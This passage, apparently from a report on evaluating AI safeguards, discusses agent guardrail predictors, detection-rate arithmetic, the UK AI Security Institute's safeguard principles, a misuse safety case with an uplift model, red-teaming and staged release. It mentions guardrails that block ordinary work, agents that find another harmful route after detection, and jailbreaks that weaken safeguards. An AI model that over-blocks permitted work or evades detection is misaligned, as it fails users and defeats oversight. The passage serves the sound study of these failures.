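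Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions given to Qwen on the office tasks. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 but reduced task completion to 13.7. The guardrail probably blocked so much ordinary work that the agent had little chance to do harm. Anyone who looked only at the safety score would choose the version with the inverted predictions.

In another version, the researchers ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported what actually happened. Even with this better information, the safety score was 84.7 and completion was 78.3, both slightly lower than with ordinary predictions. Checking one action doesn't ensure that the agent will choose safe actions later.

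Evaluators should therefore measure the detector and the system separately. In a simplified model, the share of harm prevented is

$$\text{share prevented} = \text{share detected} \times \text{share averted after detection}$$

If a detector catches 95% of dangerous actions but the agent finds another harmful route in 40% of the cases it catches, the system prevents 57% of the harm. Raising detection to 99% would increase this to 59%, while halving how often the agent finds another route would increase it to 76%. The detector's own score still helps locate the fault. Zhao and colleagues found that predictors could miss many risky actions and still have high overall accuracy, because most actions were safe.

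### The UK institute's principles

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, has proposed a procedure that ends in a decision. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| State the requirements | Specifies what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they cover and what they assume |
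| Plan the safeguards | Lists protections within the system, controls on who can use it, and ways to keep both effective |
| Document the evidence | Collects results from human attackers, fixed test sets and automated attacks |
| Plan regular reassessment | Sets out how to repeat the tests as new attacks appear |
| Decide | Explains why the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient |

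The AI Security Institute wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or review what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The steps don't include a limit on acceptable risk, so a developer could follow them all and still set a weak requirement.

### A safety case with a trigger for action

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with the institute, presents one for an imaginary AI assistant. Its central claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from misuse above a threshold $T$. The case covers novice attackers with less than $30,000.

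The developer first hires a red team, a group of skilled people who attack the safeguards. They try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each person has obtained after a given time. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how helpful it is compared with one from an unguarded model. Constant account bans would interrupt this work, so the developer tests bans separately and adds the time attackers would lose to them.

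An "uplift model" converts these times into risk. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ from each success, the yearly risk is

$$R = aD \int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards lower the risk by making the same progress take longer. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all.

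In an invented example, 100 novices a year try to cause a large-scale harm, and each has a 1% chance of success if they get 300 useful answers. Getting those answers takes 30 days with an unguarded model and 120 days with safeguards. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 120, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.4 a year to 0.05. If 0.03 a year would succeed without any AI, the guarded model adds 0.02.

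Suppose a new jailbreak cuts the extra time to 10 days, and 30% of novices would persist for 40 days. The assistant's contribution would eventually rise to 0.27 successes a year. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.05, the assistant would have passed before release but would later fail.

The developer's policy is to release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keep testing after release, and correct the problem within a month if the forecast shows the risk exceeding the threshold, for example by improving safeguards or restricting access. In a simulation where the safeguards suddenly stopped working, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because misuse attempts take time. A one-month response would be fast enough in that case, but the simulation's inputs are only illustrative.

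Testing needs to continue after release because release-day results can soon be out of date. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer dangerous biology prompts over the same months in which Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing more.

The argument also depends on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would choose people with proven skill, pay them well for successful attacks and make sure they have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may fix the weaknesses they find through its normal repair process but may not otherwise train on their requests. This keeps it from training safeguards that stop only the red team.

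Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes, for instance, that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. The method also suits slow projects better than harms that need only a few answers, because a month would be too slow a response to those harms. Cautious assumptions reduce the chance of underestimating risk, but too many of them would produce false alarms.

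A larger gap for a release decision is that the safety case's central claim concerns only misuse, so an assistant that refused every request would satisfy it. The safety case works as a fixed limit on severe harm, but the operator still needs separate limits or weights for wrongful blocks and delay.

### Release to whom

A system that fails the test for public release may be safe enough to release to a smaller group. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the expected harm from cyberattacks under several release conditions. As of June 2026, the expected harm from the most advanced models was too high for public access, even with strong safeguards, and clearly acceptable only for internal use. Access for trusted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that identity checks, monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks worked well enough. The estimates rest on assumed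 scenarios, and the paper puts more weight on the method than on the exact figures.

Developers can also wait. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Users go without the better model during the wait, but the operator doesn't have to release A simply because B isn't ready.
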